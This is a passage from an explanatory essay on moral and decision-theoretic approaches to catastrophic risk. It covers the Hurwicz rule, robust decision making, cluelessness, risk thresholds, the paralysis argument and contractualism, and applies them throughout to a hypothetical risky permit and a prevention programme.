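The limited licence is better than refusal under every estimate, so the committee can reject refusal unanimously. The full permit is better than the limited licence under the optimistic estimate but worse under the pessimistic one, so those two remain unranked.

Unranked options are not equally good. If the full permit and refusal were exactly equal in value, another $10 billion of benefit would make the permit better. But under the most pessimistic member, the permit would still be $273 billion worse than refusal, so the two would remain unranked.

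A regulator therefore needs a further rule. The "Maximal" rule allows any option unless another is better on every estimate. The stricter "Liberal" rule allows only options that are best on at least one estimate. Here, both rules allow the full permit and the licence. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that these rules let a single member of the committee make an option permissible, however many others think it is terrible. But requiring an option to be best on every estimate would let a single dissenting member block any option. Stewart's compromise, which adds a worst-case test to the Liberal rule, would select the licence.

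### The Hurwicz rule and alpha-precaution

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases:

Score = α × (value of the worst case) + (1 − α) × (value of the best case)

The weight α expresses pessimism on a scale from 0 to 1, and at α = 1 the rule becomes maximin. The American legal scholar Daniel Farber adapted the rule for regulators as the α-precautionary principle. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) says officials must decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in weighing the two. He thinks politicians and the public can understand these choices, and that a central office could set standard values of α for all agencies.

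Farber finds that the principle supports strong action on climate change even for an optimist. He takes the worst case to be a loss of $1,000 trillion and the best to be a gain of $1 trillion from warming. Even if α, the weight on the worst case, is only 0.01, doing nothing costs 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion. The worst-case estimate he cites is $10,000 trillion, which would raise the cost to about $99 trillion. For nanotechnology, which could bring large benefits as well as dangers, he favours safety research and limits on public exposure but no general halt to development.

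When each expert model gives an expected value, Farber uses α to weight the highest and lowest of these. The table shows the resulting scores for the full permit at two values of α. Refusal scores zero, so the regulator should allow the permit if the permit's score is positive.

| Whose lives count, at $7 million each | Best expected value | Worst expected value | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.9 |
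|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $1.0 trillion | −$0.28 trillion | $0.36 trillion: allow | −$0.16 trillion: refuse |
| Everyone in the world | $0.97 trillion | −$34 trillion | −$16.5 trillion: refuse | −$30.5 trillion: refuse |

If only American lives count, the decision changes when α reaches about 0.78. If everyone's lives count, it changes at about 0.03, so even most optimists would refuse.

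Using the rule here still amounts to choosing a probability. Setting α at 0.5 gives the same score as assuming a risk of about 1 in 2,000, the average of the two extreme estimates. A critic of made-up probabilities can fairly ask why a made-up α is any better. Farber would answer that choosing α presents the value judgement to the officials who ought to make it, instead of leaving it inside the experts' analysis.

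Mogensen and Thorstad raise a different objection, that the Hurwicz rule ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose two climate taxes perform about equally well if markets work perfectly and about equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better in the conditions between. The rule doesn't count this advantage, so it will select the other tax if that one is slightly better at the extremes.

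### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making to test plans across the whole range of possible futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. The method has five steps:

1. Officials and others affected agree on their goals, the available measures and the main unknowns, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
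2. The analysts run a proposed plan through the model in thousands of different futures, without first deciding how likely each one is.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and compare the new versions for cost and reliability.
5. They choose signposts, which are measurements to monitor, and triggers, which are the readings at which the plan should change.

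The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. The river supplies nearly 40 million people, and climate change has made its future flow very uncertain. The study tested the existing system in 23,508 futures up to 2060, with different combinations of river flow, demand and operating rules. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

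The analysts found that supplies to the lower part of the basin were at risk if the river's long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the average also fell below 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) They then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In each simulation, a simulated manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years, and added the next measure on the list when the readings fell too low.

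In futures with declining water supply, the two packages that gave most weight to reliability led to the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead, and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured the environment cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. No package was best by every measure, and the states went ahead with the measures that officials were least likely to regret.

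Evan Bloom (2015) extended the analysis and found that adding no measures did badly in dry futures and building everything did badly in wet ones, while plans with triggers did reasonably well in both. He also found that if a severe decline in the river's flow was about 30% likely, the study's measures would probably not be enough, and the region would need more radical ones, such as water markets. The analysts still needed to consider probabilities, but only after they had found out which ones could change the decision.

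The prevention programme's pandemic measures do well by this method because they could pay for themselves even in futures without a global catastrophe. Its measures against nuclear war and AI disasters bring most of their benefit in futures where such a disaster would otherwise have happened. For the permit, officials could issue a limited licence and suspend it after a set number of safety failures. But triggers like this help only with dangers that develop slowly enough for someone to react. A drought gives years of warning as reservoirs fall, whereas a new technology might cause a catastrophe before any signpost had changed.

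### Robust satisficing

Robust decision making is mainly a way of exploring a problem, but its developers also recommend a rule for choosing, called robust satisficing. The rule selects the option that satisfices (is good enough) across the widest range of futures, or on the largest share of the probability estimates that fit the evidence.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend the rule by comparing it to voting. Suppose each member of the committee of probabilities votes only for the option with the highest expected value. If 60% favour a climate policy combining a tax with subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone, the combined policy wins. If officials then list two versions of the combined policy, with larger and smaller subsidies, the 60% may split evenly, and the tax would win with 40%. Officials can divide any policy into versions, so the result would depend on how they wrote the list. Under approval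 voting, each member votes for every option that is good enough. Most members who approve of one combined policy will approve of the other, so listing both does not split the vote.

This works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Lempert and colleagues usually define it by regret, so that an option passes if it does nearly as well as the best alternative in each future. Adding an alternative can then change whether an existing option passes. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a regret standard does not fit catastrophes. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, every policy would pass with zero regret, even though the outcome would be catastrophic.

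The main objection is that the result depends on what officials count as acceptable and which scenarios they include. Suppose a regulator has to grant or refuse the full permit, counts only American lives, and spreads the scenarios evenly over the range of expert estimates. If "acceptable" means no expected net loss, the permit passes on 78% of the estimates and refusal passes on all of them, so the regulator should refuse. If it means an expected gain of at least $500 billion, the permit passes on 39% and refusal passes on none, so the regulator should grant it. Spreading the scenarios evenly by order of magnitude would raise the 39% to 86%. The limited licence would pass both standards on every estimate, which is a good reason to look for such an option first.

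Counting scenarios also seems to bring back the probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid. To say that a plan works in "most" futures, an analyst has to decide how much each future counts, and these weights look very much like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for sets of probability estimates. If the evidence supports only a vague opinion, no estimate in the set is the correct one, so an estimate's weight is not the probability that it is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and they admit it does not work for scenarios, because exactly one future will happen.

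They also point out that nobody has yet seen how decisions made by robust satisficing turn out over the very long run, so the case for it has to rest mainly on argument. Even if approval voting is better than voting for a single favourite, some other voting method may be better still.

### Cluelessness

A plan may look good in every scenario on the list and still have unforeseen effects. Cluelessness is the problem that these effects may be much larger than the foreseeable ones. Stewart notes that a child rescued from drowning in the Danube might grow up to commit mass atrocities.

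The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of the problem in 2016. In simple cases, people have no more reason to expect a distant harm from one act than from the other. A rescued child might commit atrocities, but might equally prevent them, so these possibilities cancel out and the rescuer can act on the foreseeable benefit. In complex cases, there are reasons to expect better long-run effects from each act, and no clear way to weigh them. Aid for schools and clinics in a poor country improves lives, but may also free money for a despotic government to spend on its army.

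In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen drew a stronger conclusion by combining complex cluelessness with sets of probabilities and the Maximal rule. If the long-run effects of two charities are uncertain enough, each will do better on some reasonable estimate, and a donor may choose either. He argued that this could apply even to a choice between preventing malaria and granting wishes to sick children, although preventing malaria seems obviously better. Unlimited concern for the future would then not support the priorities longtermists usually recommend.

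Recent work on "unawareness" goes further. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues from three premises:

- To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect that they would judge its total consequences better if they could add them all up.
- If they understand the consequences too roughly, they have no such reason.
- Their understanding of the total consequences of any act is that rough, partly because many possibilities have never occurred to them.

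It follows that concern for everyone's good, whenever and wherever they live, gives no reason to prefer one act over another.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that people may be missing something important. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without any idea of what science would later achieve. But they think ordinary expected value can handle this by including a catch-all category for everything nobody has thought of. There may be better options nobody has noticed, but this does not undermine comparisons between the known ones. They add that spending on AI safety is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous, so it is not a simple case in which the effects cancel out. They also do not think a reasonable set of probabilities would include an estimate low enough to undermine their argument, though they are less confident of this than about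 a single best guess.

DiGiovanni replies that any value given to the catch-all category is made up, because nobody can specify what is in it. He also denies that unknown effects cancel out, since discovering one of them would change what people should expect of the rest. The possibilities people think of may not be a fair sample either, because researchers may notice mainly the ones they find interesting (DiGiovanni 2025, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*). Some critics, and he lists Mogensen among them, answer that certain acts are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni thinks intuition cannot settle this, because nobody can directly see which act has the better total consequences.

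Another difficulty is determining which decisions people are clueless about. People also make everyday decisions with rough models and unknown possibilities, and nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni would trust a best guess when people understand how an action works and have succeeded in similar cases, but would suspend judgement when the comparison between actions depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that this boundary is unclear, and that at least some comparisons must be possible, such as whether to press a button guaranteed to cause an overall catastrophe.

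The case for the prevention programme is strongest, by DiGiovanni's own test, where it depends on lives saved in the next decade. Officials know a good deal about how vaccines and disease monitoring work, but have no record of success in improving the world a million years from now. But a fully impartial government would also have to count later effects, unless it had a reason to set aside those it could not assess. DiGiovanni accepts that a government or donor with such a reason should probably favour near-term causes. He also says that people who cannot compare total consequences still have other values to guide them, such as compassion and rules against dishonesty.

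## Duties not to harm, applied to risk

People who cannot tell which policy would make the world better overall may still be sure that some ways of treating others are wrong. Deontology is the family of moral theories built on duties about how to treat others, while consequentialist theories judge an act by how good its outcome is. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, mentions a standard case in which the two disagree. Killing one innocent person would provide organs to save five others. One death seems a better outcome than five, but deontologists say the killing is wrong.

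Deontologists explain this with side-constraints, which are moral bans on treating people in certain ways even when doing so would bring about more good. A side-constraint governs each person's own conduct, so nobody may kill an innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. Absolutists, such as Immanuel Kant, think no amount of good could justify breaching certain constraints. Other deontologists allow a breach when the stakes are high enough, for instance when killing one person would save a thousand. Deontologists also tend to hold that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them, which is why many of them see a moral difference between granting the risky permit and declining to fund the prevention programme.

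Philosophers usually state constraints for acts with known results. The permit applicant wants to do something that has a small chance of killing 5 billion people, without intending those deaths. Nearly every act carries some risk of killing someone. Driving a friend to the airport, for example, could kill a pedestrian. "Risk-weighted deontology" is a loose name for a family of proposals about how constraints apply to risky acts, not a single established theory.

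### Banning any risk, or only certain harm

Under the strictest proposal, an act is wrong if it has any chance of breaching a constraint. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, tests this on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. A court that allowed no chance of a mistake could never convict anyone. The same rule would stop the prevention programme, since a vaccine trial might kill a volunteer.

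The opposite proposal forbids an act only if the act is certain to breach a constraint. Hardly anything is certain, so the constraint would almost never apply. This proposal would allow the permit even if every expert put the chance of a global catastrophe at 99%.

### Risk thresholds and the agglomeration problem

The obvious compromise is a risk threshold, a probability of harm above which an act is forbidden. Critics ask why the limit should be 1% instead of 2% or 0.1%. A more serious difficulty is the agglomeration problem, which is that acts within the limit can together exceed it. Suppose the limit is 1%, and someone performs 200 acts that each have an independent 0.5% chance of killing a different innocent person. Each act is permissible, but the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is

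1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the same person did all 200 things by pressing one button, the rule would forbid it. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, doing both is permissible.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrated the problem with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Shooting a skier is permissible if he is trying to kill the people below, but not if he is unaware of the danger. Each skier's chance of being innocent is just under the limit, so the marksman may shoot the first and may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is over the limit, so the marksman may not shoot both.

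Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces too high a risk of wrongful death. Huemer objects that this rule permits endangering many people slightly but forbids endangering one person a little more. With a limit of 1%, someone could expose 10,000 people to a 0.9% risk each, which would kill about 90 of them, but could not expose one person to a 1.1% risk. The rule also fails if the same person faces several small risks, because these can add up to more than the limit.

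In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney answers the objection that any limit is arbitrary by deriving one from a widely accepted principle of rational choice, which rules out *stochastically dominated* options. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational whatever one's attitude to risk.

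Suppose you have a ticket to a match this afternoon, but you think there is a 50% chance that you promised to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, breaking a promise is the worst result and keeping one is the best. If you made no promise, going to the match is better than painting. The table shows the chance that each option turns out at least as well as each result.

| | Breaking a promise | Painting with no promise | Match with no promise | Keeping a promise |
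|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the match | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting does at least as well in every column and better in two, so you should paint. If the chance of a promise were 49%, neither option would dominate, because going to the match would have a 51% chance of doing at least as well as the third result and painting would have a 49% chance. The threshold for the chance of a promise is therefore one half in this simplest case, and it falls to 40% in a version where you are unsure whether you would enjoy the match.

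A limit of one half is far too lax for serious harm, since it would allow a judge to imprison someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats the result as a minimum standard, and deontologists can add stricter ones. He also reports that if people are unsure about many other things that affect the value of their options, the threshold can fall close to zero, and can be lower for more serious wrongs. This gives a regulator a reason to set a limit well below one half, but no way to calculate it for the permit.

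Tarsney responds to agglomeration by applying constraints to one choice at a time, so a series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. This holds even if the marksman kills both skiers with one bullet, because he still decides separately whether each skier will die. But if the only available shot would kill both, there is only one choice, and the rule forbids the shot. Tarsney accepts that this difference is extremely counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists have no better solution.

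Tarsney argues from a chain of cases. If someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, it seems they may do so a thousand times over a lifetime, although this is almost certain to kill somebody. It seems to make no difference if they take all thousand risks at once, or by pressing a single button. It also should not matter if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if the person pressing the button knows their names. But then it is permissible to kill ten named people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must deny. The absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

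Regulators face the agglomeration problem whenever they issue more than one permit. If each permit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a global catastrophe, 700 permits bring the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 50%. A government could limit total risk and count every permit against that limit. Tarsney finds such a "moral risk budget" implausible for individuals, because two people could face the same choice and only the one who had taken fewer risks before would be free to act. It seems much less strange for a government, because the same population bears the risk of every permit.

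### Multiplying a constraint by its probability

Another approach gives each constraint a weight and multiplies it by the probability of a breach. If killing someone counts as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die, a 1% chance of killing one person counts as much as letting ten people die. This approach avoids the agglomeration problem, because 200 acts that each carry a 0.5% chance of killing someone have the same total weight whether a person considers them separately or together.

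Hosein (2016), in *Deontology and Natural Hazards*, defends a deontological alternative to cost-benefit analysis for disaster policy, in which harm a government does counts for more than harm it allows. He thinks the benefit needed to justify a harm rises in proportion to the harm, which is consistent with multiplying the harm by some factor. Analysts would still have to measure costs and benefits, which he welcomes, and he says the theory needs more work.

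Lazar gives this approach a more general foundation. He keeps the ideas from standard decision theory that people can rank the possible results of an act by the strength of the reasons for and against it, and that each result should count in proportion to its probability. He drops the rule that people must choose the option with the highest expected value, because deontologists think it is often permissible to do less than the best. For example, someone with the last ticket to a play may use it even if a friend would enjoy the play slightly more.

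Lazar's ranking can include reasons other than how much good an act does, such as an agent's special reason not to kill and how reckless the agent was. He thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person does a greater wrong the more likely it was, when the soldier fired, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk shows greater disrespect. He also argues that fixed thresholds depend too much on how people describe what might happen. An official who could disregard any danger with a probability below 1% could divide a danger into separate causes until each fell below the threshold.

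Tarsney's objection to multiplying is that it gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. If every constraint has a finite weight, enough small benefits can justify killing someone. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, examines whether a theory can avoid this and still give acceptable advice about risk. Such a theory should

- give a verdict on every act
- forbid some acts that are not certain to breach a constraint
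- permit some acts that might breach one
- treat morally equivalent acts alike
- require the less wrongful of two acts that are otherwise equally good.

Lee-Stronach proves that no theory can meet all these conditions if it bans acts without comparing them with the alternatives. Any such theory needs some fixed limit, so it faces the agglomeration problem. Such a theory also can't guide a choice when every option is over the limit. If one option has a 2% chance of killing someone and the only alternative has a 50% chance, a rule with a 1% limit forbids both and treats them alike.

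Comparing options is not enough. Lee-Stronach also proves that a theory cannot maintain an absolute constraint if it maximises expected moral value and gives each good the same weight whatever else is true of the act, because enough good will always outweigh the wrong. Two kinds of rule do meet every condition. A lexical rule first minimises expected wrongdoing, and uses benefits only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this approach implausibly fanatical, since it would require accepting any loss, however large, to make a breach slightly less likely. A bounded rule limits how much good can count in favour of a wrongful act. If saving lives can never count for more than 100, and killing an innocent person counts for −1,000, no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify an act with up to a 10% chance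 of doing so.

The ceiling looks like a mathematical trick unless there is a moral reason for it. Lee-Stronach justifies it by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. Kant similarly made a good will the condition of the value of everything else, including happiness. A critic can still ask why a person's rescue should matter less because many others were rescued too.

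Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the whole idea of multiplying moral weights by probabilities. He imagines a driver who could take food to a famine more quickly by crossing farmland where children may be playing, and where the driver can't see them because the truck is so high. If children often play there, the driver must not cross. If it is harvest time and a strictly enforced rule keeps children away, the driver may be required to cross. Tenenbaum argues that the cases show only that a higher risk of harm never makes an act easier to justify, not that permission depends on a calculation of risk and benefit. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to produce as much of some value as possible, but deontologists don't think that is the purpose of morality.

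On Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and risk changes which act a person is performing. Driving across a field where children often play is a different kind of act from driving across one that is almost certainly empty. This matches how people talk about recklessness, but it is hard to turn into a rule for the permit. A regulator would have to decide whether granting it is gambling with other people's lives or approving a technology after proper care, and under Tenenbaum's approach would typically not use numerical probabilities to decide.

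### Justifying a risk to the people who bear it

The proposals so far depend on how likely an act is to harm someone. Some philosophers begin with the people at risk and ask what could justify exposing them to that risk. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people have a right against others imposing risks on them, because a risk closes off options that would otherwise have been safe. Someone who lays a trap in a field has restricted where others can safely walk, even if nobody steps in it.

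A right not to be exposed to risk cannot be absolute. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff's survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012) starts from the point that almost all activity imposes some risk on others, so an absolute right would rule out almost everything people do. Hayenhjelm and Wolff also note that a risk is not justified just because total benefits exceed total costs, since the benefits may go to some people and the risks to others.

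Hansson answers that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Road traffic may pass this test, since most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from cars, buses and ambulances. The risky permit fails it as it stands, because people abroad would bear most of the risk and get none of the $1 trillion. A wider system in which many countries issued such permits and shared the gains would be fairer but more dangerous. If 200 countries each granted one permit with a 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of at least one global catastrophe would be about 18%.

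Consent is another possible justification. It works well for a patient who agrees to an operation, but a permit that endangers all 8 billion people would need everyone's agreement, and a single refusal would block it. This requirement therefore comes close to an absolute ban on risk. A vote in the country that would benefit does not solve the problem, because people abroad would have no say. Many of those who might die are children, who are too young to consent, and future generations cannot be asked at all.

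Compensation normally follows an injury, but the dead cannot collect it, and a global catastrophe might leave no courts or insurers to pay the survivors, or no survivors at all. Any compensation for such a risk therefore has to come in advance. At $7 million per expected death, a 1 in a million chance of a global catastrophe would require payments of $35 billion, about $4 for each person in the world, which the $1 trillion gain would easily cover. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the payments would come to $35 trillion, 35 times the gain.

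The permit could therefore pay for itself only if the risk were below 1 in 35,000, the same break-even point as in the worldwide cost-benefit analysis. This approach also requires that the people at risk actually receive the money, while the cost-benefit analysis requires only that the gains could cover the losses. But the payment covers only each person's own chance of dying. Many people also care about what happens to humanity after they die, as Haggstrom pointed out in objecting to Bostrom's models, and $4 is a poor measure of that concern.

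### The paralysis argument

A duty not to harm people becomes much harder to follow if it covers the distant effects of ordinary acts. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, contend that common deontological principles then require us to do as little as possible. Their argument has four steps:

1. Everyday acts have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born, who goes on to affect countless others. Some people will die in car accidents who would otherwise have lived, and others will live who would have died.
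2. As far as anyone can tell, these effects are as likely to be harmful as beneficial.
3. The reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide benefits of the same size, so the benefits do not make up for the harms.
4. It is also worse to cause harm than to allow it, but no better to cause a benefit than to allow it. Someone who sits still merely allows whatever happens, so sitting still is better.

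MacAskill and Mogensen compare going to the supermarket to rolling a pair of magic dice for $1. A low total saves a stranger's life and a high total kills one. Most deontologists would say that nobody should roll, and the comparison implies that nobody should go to the supermarket either. MacAskill and Mogensen present this conclusion as a reason to doubt the principles that lead to it, not as advice to do nothing.

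The most natural reply is that people are not responsible for what they cannot foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say what makes an effect foreseeable in the relevant sense. Suppose effects below some probability do not count as foreseeable, and pressing a button has a chance just below that level of killing one person. If you then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, you should surely reconsider pressing it. The probability threshold must therefore depend on how bad the outcome would be.

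It seems wrong to sell weapons to a brutal dictator who will use them on civilians, even if a competitor would make the sale instead. This counts against another reply, that a harm is no longer yours if it comes about through other people's free choices. A long and obscure chain of causes doesn't remove responsibility either. If someone presses a button that starts a machine with millions of hidden parts, and the machine ends up killing a person, whoever pressed the button has killed that person.

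A more promising reply is that nobody's prospects are worse because you drove to the supermarket, since each person is as likely to gain from the distant effects as to lose. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an automated ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more people on board. Everyone in town might have a better chance of survival with the ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would still be wrong. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) proposes a related view, that causing harm is worse than allowing it only when the act raises someone's risk of harm, judged before the outcome is known. The ambulance is a difficult case for this view because it lowers each resident's overall risk of death but raises their risk of being run over.

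The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) suggests limiting constraints to harms that people intend as a goal or as a means. This is the doctrine of double effect, which many use to explain why bombing civilians is worse than bombing a military target when civilians will die as a side effect. Shoppers do not intend the accidents that follow from their trip, so the constraint does not apply to them. According to the post, this is probably not enough for most deontologists, who also think it wrong to drive over someone on the way to rescuing five others, even though that death would also be a side effect.

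*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* questions whether ordinary acts cause distant harms in the morally relevant sense. If you cut in front of a driver who is on the way to rob a bank, the robbery happens a few minutes later and unfolds differently, but you have not harmed the bank's customers. Similarly, the people on the road would have had children anyway, and those children's lives would have contained much the same mixture of good and bad. The essay adds that the paralysis argument would also forbid having children, a conclusion few deontologists accept.

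MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way out is to work very hard for the long-term future, because only the benefits of that work might be large enough to outweigh all the harm people cause along the way. The essay replies that this would not help, because making humanity more likely to survive also makes suffering on an enormous scale more likely. If causing harm counts for much more than doing good, that risk would be very hard to justify.

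Unruh's reply is more useful than the doctrine of double effect for decisions about catastrophic risk. A constraint limited to intended harms would not cover the permit, because a developer who wants profits does not intend to kill anyone. Unruh's version would allow a trip to the supermarket but apply to the permit, which is known to raise the risk to everyone alive.

### The two test cases

The table applies several of these proposals to the permit. The last three rows value every life in the world at $7 million.

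| Rule | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Never risk killing anyone | Refuse | Refuse |
| Never do what is certain to kill someone | Allow | Allow |
| Keep the chance of killing anyone below 1% | Allow | Allow |
| Limit of 1% for one death, lowered in proportion for more deaths | Refuse | Refuse |
| Count deaths caused 10 times | Refuse | Allow |
| Count deaths caused 1,000 times | Refuse | Refuse |
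| Pay everyone at risk in advance | Refuse | Allow |

A fixed limit of 1% is inadequate because it treats a risk to 5 billion people like a risk to one. Applying the limit to each person separately does not help, because at the pessimistic estimate each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 1,600, well within the limit, even though billions would die together if the disaster happened. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, getting the permit would require a risk below 1 in 500 billion, which no safety study could show.

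Multiplying the weight of deaths that a government causes gives more usable results. If those deaths count ten times as much, the permit passes only when the chance of a global catastrophe is below 1 in 350,000. If they count 1,000 times as much, the chance must be below 1 in 35 million. Deontology offers no agreed way to choose the factor. It does help answer whether to count foreigners, which cost-benefit analysis left open, because a government owes the duty not to kill to everyone, even though it may have special duties to help its own citizens.

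These results assume that the government would cause the deaths. It could reply that the developer imposes the risk and the government merely allows it. The arms dealer case suggests that other people's choices do not remove responsibility, but the dealer supplies the weapons, while the government only lifts a legal barrier. If granting a permit counts as allowing harm, the extra weight applies to the developer, who would then have a strong duty not to use the permit.

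The distinction also matters in the earlier case where refusing the permit carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a global catastrophe. Ignoring the money, someone who counts all deaths equally would grant the permit if its risk were lower than that. Someone who gives deaths caused ten times the weight of deaths allowed would grant it only if its risk were below 1 in 50,000. If the risk were between those two figures, they would refuse the permit even though refusal is more likely to end in catastrophe.

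Deontology gives much less guidance on the prevention programme. Failing to fund it leaves an existing danger in place, so the constraint against killing does not apply. Duties to help may apply, but deontologists generally agree that these do not require excessive sacrifice, and they have no formula for whether $1,200 per inhabitant is excessive. Nozick would object to forcing people to pay for such help at all. Giving extra weight to harm caused does not strengthen the case for the programme. At the pessimistic estimate, where the permit and the unfunded programme involve equal danger, a government that counts each death it causes ten times should give up ten times as much to avoid the permit as it would spend on the programme.

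The government may itself create some of the dangers that the programme addresses. If a country keeps nuclear missiles on alert or funds research on dangerous viruses, it is already imposing risks on others, and making those activities safer is part of its duty not to harm them. A deontologist can therefore demand these safety measures much more firmly than measures such as protection against a natural pandemic, which rest on the weaker duty to help.

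## What is owed to each person, present and future

Deontologists have no formula for deciding whether $1,200 per inhabitant is too much to ask people to pay for protection against a catastrophe. Contractualists approach the question by comparing what each person stands to lose under each policy. In the version the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it.

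Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* explains two limits on what counts as a reasonable objection. People may object to a principle only on the basis of how it affects them, so lower total welfare is not in itself an objection. Each complaint must also be considered separately, so a hundred people with headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh that of one person who will otherwise die.

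Under the decision rule that these limits yield, the decision-maker identifies the person with the strongest complaint against each option, then chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. The rule resembles maximin, but it depends on how much each person would lose compared with the alternative, rather than only on how bad the worst outcome is.

Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* retells Scanlon's best-known example, in which Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him however many viewers are watching, even though a large enough audience would lose more in total than Jones would gain. One defence of this view is that nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, so nobody has a complaint of that size.

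### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Jones is certain to suffer if nobody helps, but policies on catastrophic risk change only people's chances of being harmed. Contractualists can assess complaints about a risk ex ante or ex post. An ex ante complaint depends on a person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a small chance of death gives only a weak complaint. An ex post complaint belongs to whoever is eventually harmed, even if nobody can yet say who that will be.

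The philosopher Johann Frick favours the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| | Result | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
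| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 identified children die | Certain death | Death |

Frick would choose vaccine 2. The ex post view favours vaccine 1, because some children will almost certainly die under vaccine 2. That view also makes it hard to explain why vaccine 2 is better than vaccine 3, under which children whose names we already know will die.

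Frick argues from the case of a single child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 2 then gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, against 8 for vaccine 1. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same holds for every other child. Whatever happens, we could justify the choice to each child as the best one for them on the evidence. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's argument.

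Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must decide whether the villain shoots at the weak box or at the other 25. Shooting at the weak box will kill the person inside. The thicker glass of the others will save the hostages' lives but leave them disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will say to save her. If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has an expected value of (25 × 10)/26 = 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box, and (10 + 25 × 9.5)/26 = 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view then favours letting one hostage die. Rüger doesn't see why being able to see who is in the weak box should change the choice.

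Another problem, raised in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that the ex ante view cannot explain why the eventual victims of a justified risk should receive compensation.

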